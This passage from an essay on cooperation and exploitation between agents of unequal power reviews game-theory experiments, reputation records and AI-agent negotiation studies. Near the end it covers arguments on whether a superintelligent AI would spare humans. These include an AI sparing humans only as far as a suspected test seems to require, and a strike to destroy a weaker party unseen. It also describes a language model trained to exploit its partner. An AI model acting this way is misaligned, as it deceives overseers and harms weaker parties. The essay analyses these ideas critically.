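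|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Under proportional division, the weaker agent gets back what it put in, whoever its partner is. This protects it from a partner that would take more, but it gains nothing from working with a more productive agent, and an agent that can't produce anything gets nothing. Under equal division, an agent that produces 1 would get 5 by working with an agent that produces 9. But the stronger agent would also get only 5, and it could get 9 with a partner like itself, so it will refuse to share equally if such partners are easy to find. The weaker agent then has to work with its own type and earns 1, the same as under proportional division.

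When agents exchange checks, the value of each agent's work goes to its partner. An agent whose checks are worth more can therefore do fewer of them without taking advantage of the other, just as it could if partners were fixed.

### When only one side can replace the other

In the simulation by Debove and colleagues, any agent could refuse a bad offer, but in the 2016 experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, only one player in each group could choose partners. A favor was worth the same no matter who did it, so differences in productivity could not justify unequal treatment.

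The 167 students played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 rounds without knowing how long it would last. Each player got 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the defector got 50 cents. In each round, a "double player" played a separate game with each of two "single players" and could treat them differently. The single players didn't play with each other.

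In 17 groups, the partners stayed the same throughout. Another 29 groups had a third single player, who earned nothing while waiting. After every ten rounds, the double player could replace one of the active single players with the one who was waiting. Everyone saw all the decisions in their group.

An extortioner cooperates less than its partner but still makes cooperation the partner's best reply. Hilbe and colleagues classified double players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners and if the least cooperative single player in the group earned less than the most cooperative one. By this measure, 13 of the 29 double players who could replace partners were extortioners, compared with one of the 17 who could not.

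Single players had an incentive to cooperate about as often with replacement as without it. The more cooperative single player earned more in 22 of the 29 groups with replacement and in 13 of the 17 without, or 76% in both cases. But double players cooperated much less than their partners in 15 of the 29 groups with replacement, compared with only three of the 17 without.

| Groups | Double players cooperated | Single players cooperated | Double players earned per game | Single players earned per game |
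|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without replacement (17) | 38.6% | 42.4% | 20.7 cents | 18.8 cents |
| With replacement (29) | 45.3% | 55.2% | 24.3 cents | 19.4 cents |
| With replacement, extortioner (13) | 37.1% | 59.2% | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents |
| With replacement, no extortioner (16) | 51.9% | 51.9% | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

Players cooperated more when one side could choose its partners, but the side that could choose got most of the benefit. A pair earned 4.2 cents more per game with replacement than without it, and 3.6 cents of that went to the double player, who could choose. The single players' extra 0.6 cents could easily be due to chance, and it leaves out the time they spent waiting. With three single players for two places, each averaged about 13 cents per round over the whole game, compared with 18.8 cents in groups where nobody had to wait.

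Double players replaced partners much as the theory of partner choice predicts. They dropped 51% of the single players who had cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer, but only 17% of the others. Single players responded to the threat of being dropped. On average, their cooperation rose from 44% in their first ten active rounds to 57% in their last ten.

Extortioners took advantage of this. They cooperated only 43% of the time after a single player had cooperated in the previous round, while single players cooperated 78% of the time after an extortioner had. Extortioners' cooperation also fell from 44% in the first five rounds of each ten-round block to 30% in the last five. Their partners' cooperation didn't drop significantly, perhaps because the next decision about replacement was coming soon.

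Extortion did not make the pairs more productive. A pair with an extortioner earned 43.2 cents per game and a pair without one earned 44.2. The extortioner got 5 cents more than other double players, while the partner got 6 cents less than other single players.

A single player with a permanent place could guarantee at least 10 cents per round by always defecting. When the double player could replace partners, single players lost this guarantee but the double player kept it. If players equally divided the money above these guaranteed amounts, the double player would earn 10 cents more per game than each partner. The actual gap was 11 cents in groups with an extortioner and zero in the others. The close match in the groups with an extortioner may be luck, since nobody negotiated over shares and Hilbe and colleagues classified the groups partly by how unequally their members cooperated.

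An unequal position made extortion much more common, but most double players with the power to replace partners did not extort them. These 16 players earned about €6 less over the whole game than the extortioners.

### Refusing to give in

A partner can resist extortion more easily if the extortioner has nobody else to turn to. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds, with the same payoffs, against an opponent they didn't know was a computer program. For half of the students, the program practiced extortion. Its stricter version never cooperated after the student defected, and cooperated only some of the time after the student cooperated. The chances were set so that, for every cent the student earned above 10 cents per round, the program would earn about three.

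Students would still have earned more by giving in. Against the stricter program, a student who always cooperated could expect about 19 cents per round, compared with 10 for one who always defected, though full cooperation would earn the program about 37. Students facing the extortionate programs cooperated in only 34% of rounds, and a third of them did not cooperate at all in the last ten. The other students faced generous programs, designed never to earn more than their partner, and cooperated in 68% of rounds. The financial reward for cooperating was similar in both cases, so the students facing extortionate programs were giving up money to resist an unfair arrangement.

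The students' resistance also made extortion a poor strategy. The stricter program earned 19 cents per round, half of what it could have earned, while the generous programs earned nearly 24. When students cooperated 10 percentage points less with the stricter program, the program lost 2.9 cents per round and the students lost 1.1.

In the 2016 experiment, only a few single players opposed an extortioner, and the double player usually replaced them soon afterwards. In groups with an extortioner, the least cooperative single player earned €4.59 over the whole game, compared with €7.53 in the other groups with replacement. The two experiments differ in other ways, since the program could not change its strategy and the double players could. But extortion was also rare among the 17 double players who had to keep their partners.

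Reinforcement learners have no sense of fairness that would make them resist an unequal split. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small language model on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One simply learned from its own rewards, while the other was given a summary of past play and learned to influence how its partner changed. The second earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.1, whereas two ordinary learners defected and earned 1 each. The exploited partner did worse than an extorted agent would, because an extorted agent does best by cooperating, while this one could have earned at least 1 by always defecting.

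The result changes when both agents can extort. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) first trained an agent to adapt to its partner during a game. They then trained a second agent against it, which learned to extort the first. But when they trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more.

### How outside options change what people call fair

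People might limit such inequality by objecting to it, but what they consider fair also depends on their position. In *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions*, Lois and Riedl (2022) had pairs of people earn 100 units together in a counting task. One player proposed a division and the other set a minimum acceptable offer. If the offer was below that minimum, either both got 35 units or one got 60 and the other 10. The unequal fallback payoffs are ten times the outside options in the example at the start, and dividing the remaining 30 units equally would give the stronger player 75 units and the weaker one 25.

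Demands moved in that direction, but not nearly as far. In the first experiment, proposers with a fallback of 60 kept 8.5 units more than those with 35, while those with 10 kept about as much as those with 35. Only responders settled for less when their fallback was 10. The minimum they would accept was 12.7 units lower than that of responders with 35.

Players with a fallback of 60 also thought it fair to keep more for themselves. Weaker players mostly still considered an equal split fair, even when they accepted less. The exception was responders who had a fallback of 10 because of their performance in an earlier task, rather than bad luck, and who thought it fair to receive less.

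Stronger players seem to change their views of what is fair partly to justify their own demands. Lois and Riedl found that the players' demands helped explain the effect of power on these views. When a computer made the demands for them, that link disappeared.

Outside observers also favor the stronger side in a negotiation, even though they have nothing to justify. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked people for the morally best way to split a fixed sum between two others. When the two had to reach an agreement, most people favored the one with the stronger bargaining position, and standard bargaining models predicted their answers closely. When the money was a donation and the two didn't have to agree, people preferred an equal split or one that helped the disadvantaged person. *Hard bargains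 and even splits* reports the same reversal among 6,304 people in nine countries.

Observers also judge the same behavior differently depending on who has the stronger bargaining position. Le Pargneux and Cushman's *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* reports five experiments with 3,025 people. In one scenario, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Sam has the stronger position because he has less to lose if neither goes. Across the experiments, participants found it more acceptable for the person in the stronger position to ask the other to do an unpleasant job, or to refuse to do it.

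A reputation system that relies on such judgments could make one-sided bargains easier to sustain. Observers might excuse the firm's agent for insisting on 7.5 of the 10 units, but give the small trader's agent a lower rating for refusing 2.5. Even a slight advantage might be enough to have this effect, since Le Pargneux and Cushman found that judgments depended on which side was stronger, not on how much stronger it was.

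## What restrains a strong agent that exploits weaker ones

If observers excuse the firm's agent for driving a hard bargain, its reputation may not suffer when it treats the small trader's agent badly. Weaker agents can still avoid it, and it then loses whatever they would have contributed. The firm's agent may also depend on a stronger agent, such as a large bank's, which may treat it the way it treated the small trader's agent. Simulations of learning agents provide evidence that avoidance can work. The support for judgment by stronger agents comes from arguments and a small simulation posted on internet forums.

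### A contest that the stronger agent always wins

In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated groups of 20 agents that compete over resources. In each round, every agent visits one other agent, and each of the two chooses whether to yield or be aggressive.

| Payoff to the agent | Other agent yields | Other agent is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0.6 | 0.4 |
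| Agent is aggressive | 1 | f if it is the stronger, 0 if it is the weaker |

Power here means the ability to win a conflict. Every agent has a rank, and the higher-ranked agent wins every fight, however small the gap. The value of winning a fight, f, lies between 0 and 1.

Biologists call this a hawk-dove game. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent does better to yield to an aggressive opponent it can't beat, because it then gets 0.4 instead of 0. The snowdrift game has the same structure, and Colnaghi and colleagues found that defecting against weaker partners in that game can be advantageous.

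Cooperation also means something different here, namely keeping to a convention that avoids fights, such as hosts yielding to visitors. Under that convention, the visitor gets 1 and the host gets 0.4. With one visit per agent in each round, the average agent earns 1.4 per round. The opposite convention, in which visitors yield to hosts, works just as well.

The agents learn by reinforcement. Each one keeps a weight for every agent it could visit, and separate weights for yielding and being aggressive, both as a visitor and as a host. It picks an option with a probability proportional to its weight, apart from occasional random errors. After each round, all weights shrink by 1%, and the agent adds its payoff to the weights of the options it used. A profitable visit makes the agent more likely to visit the same host again, while a lost fight adds nothing. Agents don't know anyone's rank in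 advance and don't hear about each other's experiences, so reputation plays no part in their choice of partner.

### When meetings are random

In the first of three models, agents meet at random and their ranks never change. Against an aggressive opponent, the top-ranked agent earns f by fighting and 0.4 by yielding. Once f reaches 0.4, it has no reason to yield to anyone. An agent that outranks only a share R of the others wins only that share of its fights, so it needs R × f to be at least 0.4. With 20 agents, the condition holds for:

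| Value of winning a fight (f) | Agents with no reason to yield |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 7 |
| 0.76 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 |

Foley and colleagues call agents "bullies" if they are aggressive both at home and on visits. While bullies are few, the other agents keep to their convention, and even the weakest can do well as a visitor. Middle-ranked hosts learn to yield because so many visitors could beat them, which also benefits weak visitors.

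As f rises, more agents become bullies. Once more than half of the agents it meets are aggressive, an agent that loses every fight does better by always yielding. In the simulations, the convention collapsed near f = 0.7, and the top half of the population then always fought while the bottom half always yielded. Even at f = 0.6, where most agents still followed the convention, 31% of meetings ended in fights, and the bullies earned more than everyone else.

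### When agents can stay away

In the second model, ranks are still fixed but agents learn whom to visit. The first bully again appears when f reaches 0.4, but this time the convention survives even at f = 1, and it is always that hosts yield. Agents learn to visit those they outrank and to avoid hosts that beat them. The share of bullies peaks at about 20% of the population, at f = 0.7, and the top-ranked agent ends up with few or no visitors.

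When agents avoid bullies, the relationship between rank and earnings reverses. When f is high, each agent visits all the agents it outranks about equally often. The lowest-ranked agent would then receive about 3.5 visits per round. It would earn 1.4 from these visits and 1 from its own, for a total of 2.4. The top-ranked agent would earn only the 1 from its own visit.

In this model, weaker agents don't need to coordinate or even communicate to restrain a bully. They don't need to learn quickly either, since the convention survived when agents adjusted their choice of partner far more slowly than their behavior. Researchers who study early human societies, by contrast, have usually assumed that weaker individuals had to band together to punish, exile or kill a bully.

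But avoidance does not stop the bully from taking from others. Hosts cannot refuse a visit, so the top-ranked agent still gets 1 from each visit while its host gets 0.4. It loses only the 0.4 it could have earned from each visitor by yielding at home.

These agents become bullies partly because they are shortsighted. A host learns from what it earns on the visits it receives and ignores the visits it loses by fighting. At f = 0.6, the top-ranked agent gains 0.2 by fighting a visitor instead of yielding, and it loses 0.4 for each future visit that no longer happens. If it looked ahead, it would yield whenever it expected a fight to lose it more than half a future visit. At f = 1, that threshold would rise to one and a half visits. Avoidance could therefore deter a strong agent that plans ahead, but these learners discover the loss only after their visitors have gone, and even then they don't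 connect it to their own behavior.

### When power depends on partners

A bully in the second model loses income but stays just as strong. In the third model, the program ranks agents again every 1,000 rounds by accumulated payoff, so an agent that loses income also loses power.

This produces a cycle. An agent that yields at home attracts many visitors, earns more than others and rises in rank. Once it outranks most of its visitors, it learns that it can win fights at home and stops yielding. Its visitors then learn to go elsewhere. The host loses the income they brought and falls in rank until it loses fights again, which teaches it to yield. Visitors return and the cycle starts over. Agents are almost always aggressive as visitors throughout the cycle, so only their behavior as hosts changes.

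Foley and colleagues found that every agent passed through all the ranks and spent about 5% of its time in each, which is an equal share with 20 agents. Agents also earned equal amounts over the long run. They cycled through the ranks faster as f increased, because strong agents turned aggressive sooner and lost their visitors sooner.

Fights made up about 11% of meetings, a smaller share than when meetings were random but a larger one than when ranks were fixed. Each visitor learns that a host has become aggressive only by losing to it. A shared record might reduce these losses, since visitors could learn from one another's defeats.

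The cycle needs both the freedom to avoid bullies and a link between income and power:

| | Power is fixed | Power depends on accumulated payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Random meetings | Bullies earn the most | Bullies earn the most, so they keep their rank |
| Chosen partners | Bullies lose visitors but keep their rank | Bullies lose visitors, fall in rank and learn to yield |

The cycles also depend on hosts gaining power when they yield to visitors. In one test, Foley and colleagues removed that gain by subtracting at least 0.4 from each payoff when they calculated ranks. The cycles disappeared and ranks changed erratically, although most agents still followed the convention.

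Slow learning can also keep a bully in power for a long time. When agents revised their choice of partner at a hundredth of the usual speed and f was 0.4, a quarter of the simulations had cycles that lasted longer than the million-round run. Foley and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the rich often get richer even in societies where people can freely change partners.

### A strong agent with its own resources

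The firm's agent gets its computing budget from the firm, not from the agents it works with. If they all avoid it, it loses their checks but keeps its budget, so it is more like a bully with a fixed rank than one whose power depends on its partners.

Foley and colleagues didn't model outside income, but judging by their payoffs, a bully might not need much of it. A bully with no visitors earns 1 per round, while the average agent earns about 1.4. With another 0.4 per round from elsewhere, the bully would accumulate resources as fast as the average agent and might never fall far enough behind to start yielding again. With another 1.4, it could keep up with the popular host, which earns 2.4.

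Weaker agents may also lose more by avoiding a bully than they do in this model. In the model, a visitor earns 1 from any host that yields, whatever the host's rank, so a bully offers nothing that visitors can't get elsewhere. In the experiment by Stallen and colleagues, by contrast, a rich, productive player could be the better partner even when it gave a much smaller share. Agents that depend on such a partner may put up with poor treatment.

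The model also assumes that bullies can't stop others from leaving. In a real market, a strong agent might require exclusive contracts or refuse to work with anyone who deals with its competitors. It would then win fights and also leave its partners with fewer alternatives.

### The judgment of a stronger agent

An agent that doesn't need weaker partners may still have to deal with stronger ones. In his essay *Why There Is Hope For An Alignment Solution* (2024), Joseph Chu applies this idea to how a superintelligent AI might treat humans. He argues that such an AI couldn't rule out a more powerful being that can see what it does, and that the AI's treatment of humans would show such a being whether the AI generally cooperates. Chu calls this "superrational signalling."

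A simple version of the argument, also from a forum post, involves a series of civilizations, each stronger than the last. When a civilization discovers a weaker one, it can be kind, which gives each of them a payoff of 2, or exploit it, which gives the stronger one 3 and the weaker one 0. The weaker civilization can't retaliate, but the stronger one may later meet a civilization stronger than itself. The proposed rule is to treat a weaker civilization at least as well as that civilization treated the one below it.

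Let p be the chance that a civilization will meet a stronger one that saw what it did and follows the rule. If it is kind now, it earns 2 and can expect another 2p. If it exploits, it earns 3 and that stronger civilization gives it nothing. Kindness therefore pays if

2 + 2p ≥ 3,

or p ≥ 1/2.

For p to be that high, a stronger agent must be likely to come along, to have observed the earlier behavior, and to follow the rule. If each of these has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, p is about 51% and kindness is barely better than exploitation. If each has a 70% chance, p is only 34%. A stronger agent that is kind to everyone doesn't count toward p, because it gives an exploiter 2 as well.

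The threshold is one half because exploitation gains 1 and the later punishment takes away 2. In general, to deter exploitation, p must be at least the gain from exploitation divided by the loss from punishment. Suppose the firm's agent saves 1 unit by skipping a check for the small trader's agent, but could lose a partnership worth 10 units with the bank's agent. It should do the check if there is at least a 10% chance that the bank's agent will find out and refuse to work with it. Stronger agents can deter petty exploitation more easily than exploitation that brings large gains.

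Delayed punishment makes the threshold harder to reach. If an agent values later payoffs only half as much as present ones, even certain punishment does no more than offset the gain of 1.

We have little basis for estimating p in the superintelligence case. Chu considers three kinds of powerful observer: advanced aliens, visitors from the future or a parallel world, and the creators of a simulation in which we live. If each has a 50% chance of existing, he calculates, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. This assumes the three possibilities are independent, and the 50% figures are only illustrative. With 10% for each, the chance would be 27%. Even at 87.5%, there would have to be a 57% chance that an existing observer was watching, followed the rule and would eventually meet the AI.

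Chu makes an exception for an agent that can destroy another in a single strike without being seen. The two are then in a one-shot game, and defecting is the rational choice. He thinks this is unlikely in space, where light carries evidence of events to distant observers, but he accepts that a large enough difference in power could let the stronger side win with one strike.

### Punishing an exploiter without becoming one

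The rule also has to protect those who enforce it. Suppose civilization B has exploited A and then meets C, which is stronger. The rule allows C to exploit B in return. But if a still stronger civilization, D, looks only at whether C was kind, it will exploit C. C would earn 3 from punishing B and nothing from D, whereas sparing B would earn it 2 from B and 2 from D. C therefore spares B, and B earns a total of 5, compared with 4 if it had been kind to A.

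To avoid this, observers need an assessment rule that excuses exploiting an exploiter. C can then punish B and still expect kindness from D. But D has to know what B did to A as well as what C did to B, so a record of C's own actions would not be enough.

### If someone is known to be the strongest

Suppose there are five agents, A to E, ordered from weakest to strongest, and everyone knows that nobody is stronger than E. E has no one to fear, so it exploits D no matter how D has behaved. D can foresee this, so it has nothing to gain from being kind to C. C then has no reason to be kind to B, and B has no reason to be kind to A. The rule fails at every level, even though only E was out of reach of punishment.

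Uncertainty can prevent this. If E thinks it has a 60% chance of meeting a stronger agent that knows E's record and follows the rule, it expects 3.2 from kindness and 3 from exploitation. E will then be kind to D if D was kind to C, which gives D a reason to be kind. If E puts the chance at 40%, kindness is worth only 2.8, so E exploits D. If the others know what E believes, cooperation again fails at every level below E.

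In the forum discussions, one critic raised the same problem, arguing that an agent that knows it is the strongest would ignore the rule, and that weaker agents would know this. A defender of the argument replied that no agent could be sure it was the strongest in a universe about 13.8 billion years old, where others may have had a long head start. That reply is reasonable for civilizations spread across space, but less convincing for AI agents in a single market, where everyone may know which company has the largest computing budget. The stronger party that restrains the largest agent might have to be the platform operator or a regulator that can shut the agent out.

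An endless chain of stronger agents doesn't guarantee kindness. If all of them exploit whoever they meet, p is zero. A single agent that switches to kindness then earns 2 instead of 3 and gets nothing for it later, so universal exploitation is also an equilibrium. An agent that is first the stronger party and later the weaker one earns 4 if everyone is kind and 3 if everyone exploits, but no agent can bring about the better outcome alone. If agents are certain to meet a stronger one that knows their record, kindness is worthwhile only if at least half of those stronger agents follow the rule.

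According to the forum post, agents will move toward the better equilibrium once enough of them have changed. That may be harder if strength depends on accumulated resources. Exploiters earn 3 where kind agents earn 2, so they may be overrepresented among the strong. Suppose half of all agents follow the rule, but exploiters are twice as likely to become the stronger party in a later meeting. Then only a third of the stronger agents will be rule-followers, which is too few for kindness to earn more than exploitation. In Foley and colleagues' third model, exploiters lost power because their partners avoided them. This can't happen in the forum argument, because weaker civilizations can't choose whom they meet.

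Defenders of the argument reply, first, that protecting weak agents takes only a small share of a strong agent's resources and, second, that an alliance of kind agents could concentrate on growth and defense until it was strong enough to resist exploiters. If the first reply is right, a strong agent gains less from exploitation, so kindness requires a lower p. The second assumes that the alliance stays together. Critics asked what would enforce agreements between members of very different strength and whether weak members would ever give back the resources used to include them.

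### What the stronger agent wants

The argument also assumes that the stronger agent cares how weaker ones are treated. Chu first defended this assumption in *The Alpha Omega Theorem* (2017), which argues that a new superintelligence should expect that an older and more powerful one already exists. He reasoned that the older one probably has some use for humans or wishes them well, since they have survived.

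A reader objected that if the survival of humans shows that a powerful being wants them alive, then by the same reasoning their suffering shows that it wants them to suffer, and an AI should be as reluctant to help them as to kill them. Chu replied that human life has improved over time, and that the direction of change is better evidence of what the being wants than the present state of the world. But the same improvement could have happened if the being never intervened or didn't exist.

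Another reader pointed out that the stronger agent could have almost any values and that punishment might come billions of years too late. An AI that wanted to cause suffering could do so until then, and punishment wouldn't undo it. Chu replied that opposing a dominant superintelligence would be futile in the long run. This doesn't answer the objection, because an agent may care about what it achieves before it loses.

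A more modest suggestion in the same discussion was that an AI might suspect its makers of testing it in a simulation. If sparing humans took few of its resources and failing the test meant losing everything, even a small chance of being tested could be enough to make it spare them, just as a small chance of being checked is enough for the firm's agent that could lose a valuable partnership. But such an AI would have a reason to do only as much as the test seemed to require.

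### A simulation with aggressors and avengers

Chu also wrote a computer simulation to see whether cooperative agents could survive among stronger exploiters. Its players play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their points serve as their power, so a difference in points changes the payoffs in a match, and a player whose points fall to zero dies. The simulation publicly labels a player an aggressor if it defects first against a non-aggressor.

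Three of the strategies are especially relevant:

- An Opportunist defects against weaker players and plays tit-for-tat with the rest.
- An Enforcer plays tit-for-tat, but opens with defection against anyone labeled an aggressor.
- An Avenger never forgives a defection and also retaliates against aggressors that have harmed only others.

By default, 60 of the 150 players use cooperative strategies, which never defect first against a player who isn't an aggressor. About 15 of them, or 25%, survive to round 200, compared with less than 1% of the other players. In a version with 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, an average of 25 Avengers survive and no Opportunists do. Cooperative players survive more often in these runs, but between half and three quarters of them still die.

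Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlives everyone else. Enforcers are not enough to prevent this, and Chu doesn't know why. This may be because an Enforcer goes back to cooperating as soon as the aggressor does, which lets a strong aggressor keep the points it has taken, while an Avenger keeps defecting against it.

Chu then replaced the public label with alliances. Players became allies by cooperating with each other, and anyone who defected first against one of them became an enemy of all the victim's allies. Cooperative players still won the vast majority of the time. They also usually won when the victim of a first defection had a 50% chance of being mistaken for the attacker, though Opportunists won slightly more often than they did without such mistakes. Chu attributes this to exploiters attacking repeatedly, so that their allies eventually identify them.

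Chu's simulation shows that collective retaliation can defeat exploiters that grow stronger as they win, but it is weaker evidence that exploiters would change their behavior. Chu wrote the strategies by hand and players keep them for life, so Opportunists die out but cannot learn restraint. Foley and colleagues' agents could at least learn to yield again after they lost power.

A reader asked why agents would use this particular standard to decide whom to punish. Chu answered that it greatly improves their chances of survival, and that he hoped this would be obvious enough for many agents to adopt it. But the benefit depends on how many others already retaliate, so his answer doesn't explain how the first few Avengers would survive. They also bear the burden of punishing aggressors while other cooperative players benefit, much like the tit-for-tat learners in the study by Anastassacos and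 colleagues. The same reader warned that a model like this can easily be unrealistic. Chu agreed that it needed more scrutiny and described it as a deliberately simple first version.

The Opportunist is also a problem for the idea that strong agents will judge others by how they treat the weak. If the firm's agent is an Opportunist, it exploits the small trader's agent but reciprocates with the bank's agent. As long as the bank's agent expects to remain stronger than the firm's agent, it can expect this cooperation to continue. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the bank's agent earns 2 per round. If it becomes the weaker one, it loses 1 in the round when the firm's agent first defects, and can then retaliate or leave. That risk alone is rarely enough reason to reject the firm's agent as a partner.

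But the bank's agent can avoid even a small risk of exploitation without giving up any productivity if another candidate is equally productive and treats weaker partners well. So a strong agent that mistreats weaker ones is more likely to lose the partners it wants if it has close competitors for them.

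## When the reputation record misleads

A strong agent that mistreats weaker ones loses partners only if those partners can find out about it. Even when every entry is true, a reputation record can fail to show the mistreatment, depending on what is entered, how the entries are combined and who judges them.

### Amount or share

Suppose the firm's agent has 100 units to spend on helping others and gives 10, while the small trader's agent has 5 and gives them all. The firm's agent ranks first if the log records the total each agent gives (10 to 5), but the trader's agent ranks first if it records the share of its units each agent gives (100% to 10%). If only amounts count, the trader's agent can never score above 5, which the firm's agent can match by giving 5% of what it has.

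Both scores help in choosing a partner, and which one matters more depends on how stable wealth is, as in Raihani and Barclay's experiment. The record misleads when observers treat the amount as a measure of character.

Hackel and Zaki (2018), in *Propagation of Economic Inequality Through Reciprocity and Reputation*, found that people do this. They gave some participants 200 points and others 60, and each could share 20% or 50% of their points with someone else.

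| Giver has | Shares 20% | Shares 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 40 | 100 |
| 60 points | 12 | 30 |

A stingy rich giver gave more than a generous poor one. Recipients saw how much each giver had and how much it shared. In a surprise task afterwards, they could send points back. They sent more to generous givers, and also more to rich givers than to equally generous poor ones, although they had nothing to gain from it.

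In a second experiment, recipients rated givers from one to five stars. Even among givers who never shared half, the richer ones got 0.8 stars more, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Reciprocity Can Magnify Inequality*. Investors then chose the top-rated giver 93% of the time, so a modest difference in ratings could greatly affect how often a giver was chosen. A model in which people learn from the size of their rewards reproduced the results. Reinforcement-learning agents learn similarly, so they may well favor rich partners too.

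People can misjudge others more when they can't see what each person has. In *Invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich*, Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2019) had people play a public goods game with incomes that mirrored the US distribution. When incomes were hidden, players punished the poor for their small contributions and rewarded the rich for their large ones. When players could see incomes, they did the opposite, because the rich had given a smaller percentage. In another experiment, participants saw how much five New York school districts contributed to public education and could impose extra taxes on them. They mostly taxed poorer districts when they didn't know incomes and wealthier ones when they did.

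Showing what each agent had as well as what it gave could make the record fairer, but it might also reduce cooperation. In the network experiments in *Inequality and Visibility of Wealth in Experimental Social Networks* (Nishi et al., 2015), people cooperated less, had fewer connections and ended up with less wealth when they could see how rich the others were. A log might avoid this by publishing only the share of its endowment that each agent gave. Someone would still have to verify the endowment, since an agent that had 100 units and gave 10 could claim to have had only 10 and appear to have given everything.

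A log that marks each act as cooperation or defection can still mislead, because someone has to decide how much an agent must give for the act to count as cooperation. De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008), in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, point out that when agents can offer any amount, the same offer may be cooperative in one setting and selfish in another. Their learning agents had to agree on how to divide a sum, and reputation brought them no convincing benefit.

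### Averages over strong and weak partners

Now suppose the log counts how many of its owed checks each agent completed. The firm's agent owed 80 checks to strong partners and 20 to weak ones. It completed nearly all of the checks it owed to strong partners but fewer than half of those it owed to weak ones, much like the Opportunist in Chu's simulation. A second agent treated strong and weak partners about equally.

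| | Checks done for strong partners | Checks done for weak partners | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's agent | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84% |
| Second agent | 67 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 84% |

An overall score can't distinguish the two, but a record split by partner strength can.

The overall score becomes even less informative if mistreated partners leave. Suppose an agent treats ten strong partners well for 20 rounds each and cheats ten weak ones, who all leave after the first round. The log then contains 200 good entries and 10 bad ones, for a score of 95%, although the agent cheated half of its partners. Counting each partner once would lower the score to 50%. The difference in duration is realistic, since partnerships between rich, productive players and the poorest were also short in the experiment by Stallen and colleagues.

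A split record lets the small trader's agent check how a candidate treats weak partners. It may also help the firm's agent, because the bank's agent can see that strong partners got 95% of their checks. If the bank's agent cares only about how it will fare, the split reduces the firm's incentive to treat weak partners well.

People seem to consider a partner's power when they read a record. *When it pays to be kind* (Inesi, Adams and Gupta, 2021) reports three experiments in which observers gave people less credit for kindness toward someone powerful. That is sensible, since the kind person may only have wanted something in return. Agents would need a similar rule for a split record to restrain an Opportunist. They would also need enough entries in the weak-partner column, because one or two bad ones could be accidents.

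### Losses that nobody notices

A record built from partners' ratings also depends on partners knowing when they have done badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that they may not know when the other side has a better negotiator. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then haggled on their behalf for a week without consulting them. Each participant had $100 to spend, and they exchanged real goods at the end.

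Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants didn't know how the markets differed, or that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one, until they completed a survey.

Participants completed about two more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Across all four markets, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but they may overstate Opus's bargaining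 skill if it also found better opportunities.

Yet participants rated the deals as equally fair. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal favored neither side, the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Satisfaction with individual deals didn't differ detectably either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. They answered after seeing their results from all four markets.

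It isn't surprising that people missed the difference. In the real market, 69 participants made 186 deals, or fewer than three sales each. The gap averaged $3.64, but judging by the statistical test Anthropic reports, it varied by about $9 from item to item. Someone would have to see about 25 items sold by both models before the gap clearly stood out from chance.

An agent therefore cannot get a bad reputation through complaints about an advantage nobody notices. This is an inference, because Project Deal did not test reputation. The Opus agents also had not defected in the usual sense, since both sides agreed to every deal. Watching for aggressive bargaining would not help either. Some participants told their agents to negotiate hard, but this had no significant effect on whether their items sold or, after accounting for their higher asking prices, on how much they sold for.

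To detect such an advantage, a platform would have to log the terms of each deal and compare them with the terms others got for similar goods. It could do this across thousands of deals, although the same bicycle would rarely be sold twice. For the two report-writing agents, it could count the errors each check caught instead of asking whether the recipient was satisfied.

### Observers who disagree

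Observers can see the same act and still disagree about what it says about the agent. One reason is that many assessment rules take the partner's reputation into account as well as the act. Four rules are common in research on indirect reciprocity:

| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
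| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

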